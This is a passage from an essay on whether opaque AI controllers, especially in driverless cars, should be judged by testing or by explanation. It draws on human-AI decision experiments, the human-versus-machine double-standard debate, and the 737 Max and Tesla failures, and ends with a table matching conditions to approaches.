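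People who certify machines don't seem to regard testing and explanation as alternatives. Engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways helped write *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), which lists probabilistic assessment, explainability and verifiability as three of seven separate challenges.

### Whether explanations help people decide

Buijsman replies to the reliability camp that an accurate system doesn't guarantee good decisions, because people follow it at the wrong times. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They then saw the answer of an AI system that was 86% accurate and could change their own. They scored 55.5% without the AI's help and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72% of the time, which explains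 why their scores didn't improve, but not why they fell slightly.

Other people rely on AI too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with AI assistance. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate spent less time on the task and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't help much. In a study by Yin and colleagues (2019), participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

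These experiments support only half of Buijsman's case. They show that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the decisions people make with it, but not that explanations would have helped, because the figures he reports concern only advice without explanations.

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with AI systems. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from AI systems about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

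The robot-planning experiment that Garlan describes was more encouraging, because people were better at judging the robot's plan when they saw it contrasted with an alternative. This may be because they could compare the two plans against a standard they already had, while Bansal's participants mostly got arguments for an answer they couldn't check. Neither experiment involved an accident or a machine about to cause one. Today's language models also write far more persuasive explanations than the systems of 2021 did, so people could well accept wrong advice more often.

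Buijsman thinks people can still use opaque AI, but in supporting roles, so that they can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. He wants to avoid arrangements in which AI largely makes the decision and a person only checks its output. He considers it unlikely that high-risk systems will act on people directly, but a driverless car does so whenever it brakes or fails to brake. For such cars, his argument applies best to the engineers and officials who decide whether a fleet may operate. They too can accept a bad explanation because it sounds good, as did anyone who believed that the Cruise accident was an "edge case".

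### A double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that many critics expect too much transparency from machines. Human brains are opaque too, and the reasons people give for their decisions are often made up afterwards. Even judges have discretion that higher courts can review only within narrow limits. Zerilli and colleagues therefore want the kind of explanation we accept from people, such as which factors counted and how much, and see no general need to inspect a system's inner workings. They think the transparency we demand should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. They would accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and less biased than people.

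Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the difference in standards for people and machines to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. If they are right, we are too confident in human explanations, and we may be asking too little of people rather than too much of machines.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque. But he argues that the opaque processes in people are stable, much the same in everyone, and fairly safe, while those in AI systems vary from one system to the next and change quickly. His main example is an AI system that turns the universe into paper clips, but a smaller example from Buijsman also supports the point. Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Drivers can't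 say exactly how they recognise a traffic light either, but we know from long experience that they don't make this mistake.

Human drivers are not entirely safe, since they fall asleep, drive drunk and look at their phones. But people know these failures well, and police, employers and road designers have had a century to adapt to them. Hill's argument would be weaker if a particular controller stayed the same long enough for people to learn its failures equally well.

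Explanations of the kind people give can also be too shallow to guide a repair. In 2018, a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down. A human-style explanation would be that the software "believed" the nose was too high and responded sensibly. To fix the software, engineers needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor at a time. Unlike a pilot's brain, software can be inspected and redesigned, so it seems reasonable to demand a deeper explanation where one is available and useful, even if we can't demand it of people.

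### What the positions disagree about

People disagree partly because they have different purposes. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it prevents people from making sure that a system works beyond its original data, or from making good decisions with it. With controllers, it also helps to ask what purpose an explanation would serve. Someone who wants to prevent failures before deployment may learn most from tests. Engineers repairing a failure need to know what produced it. A court deciding whether to hold somebody accountable may need to know what the company knew and whether it tested properly, which the controller's inner workings can't show.

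The other disputes are more factual. One is whether anyone can check an explanation. Rudin assumes that users of a black box usually can't, which fairly describes a defendant facing a COMPAS score. An engineer with the exact software and a complete record is much better able to check one. The rarity and severity of the harm also matter, because London's trials work for a common disease, but nobody can run enough of them for an accident that happens once in a hundred million miles.

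| Conditions | What fits best |
| --- | --- |
| Failures are common, mild and alike, and the software seldom changes | Testing, as the reliability camp recommends |
| A readable model performs as well as a black box | Rudin's rule |
| A rare failure has caused severe harm, and the rest of the fleet may share the fault | Gilpin's rule, with a tested explanation as the condition for returning to service |
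| Someone wants to know whether a decision about them was fair | Reasons of the kind Zerilli and colleagues describe, if someone has checked that they are true |
| Nobody can check the explanation | Tests, and tight limits on what the machine may do |

Records are useful in every row of the table. They can't prevent a first accident, but with good records a company can run a controller that produces no explanations and still have a reasonable chance of explaining a failure later. This is cheaper than making every controller produce a justification for its actions as it runs, and an explanation based on records is easier to test.

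The hardest case is a severe failure that nobody can explain despite good records. Under Gilpin's rule, the fleet would stay parked. If people drove instead and crashed more often, parking the fleet could cause more deaths than it prevented. A regulator might then let the fleet run at lower speeds or on fewer roads, where an unexplained fault would do less damage. The regulator would first need good evidence that the fleet was safer than the drivers replacing it. For rare, severe harm, gathering that evidence takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and the software keeps changing in the meantime.
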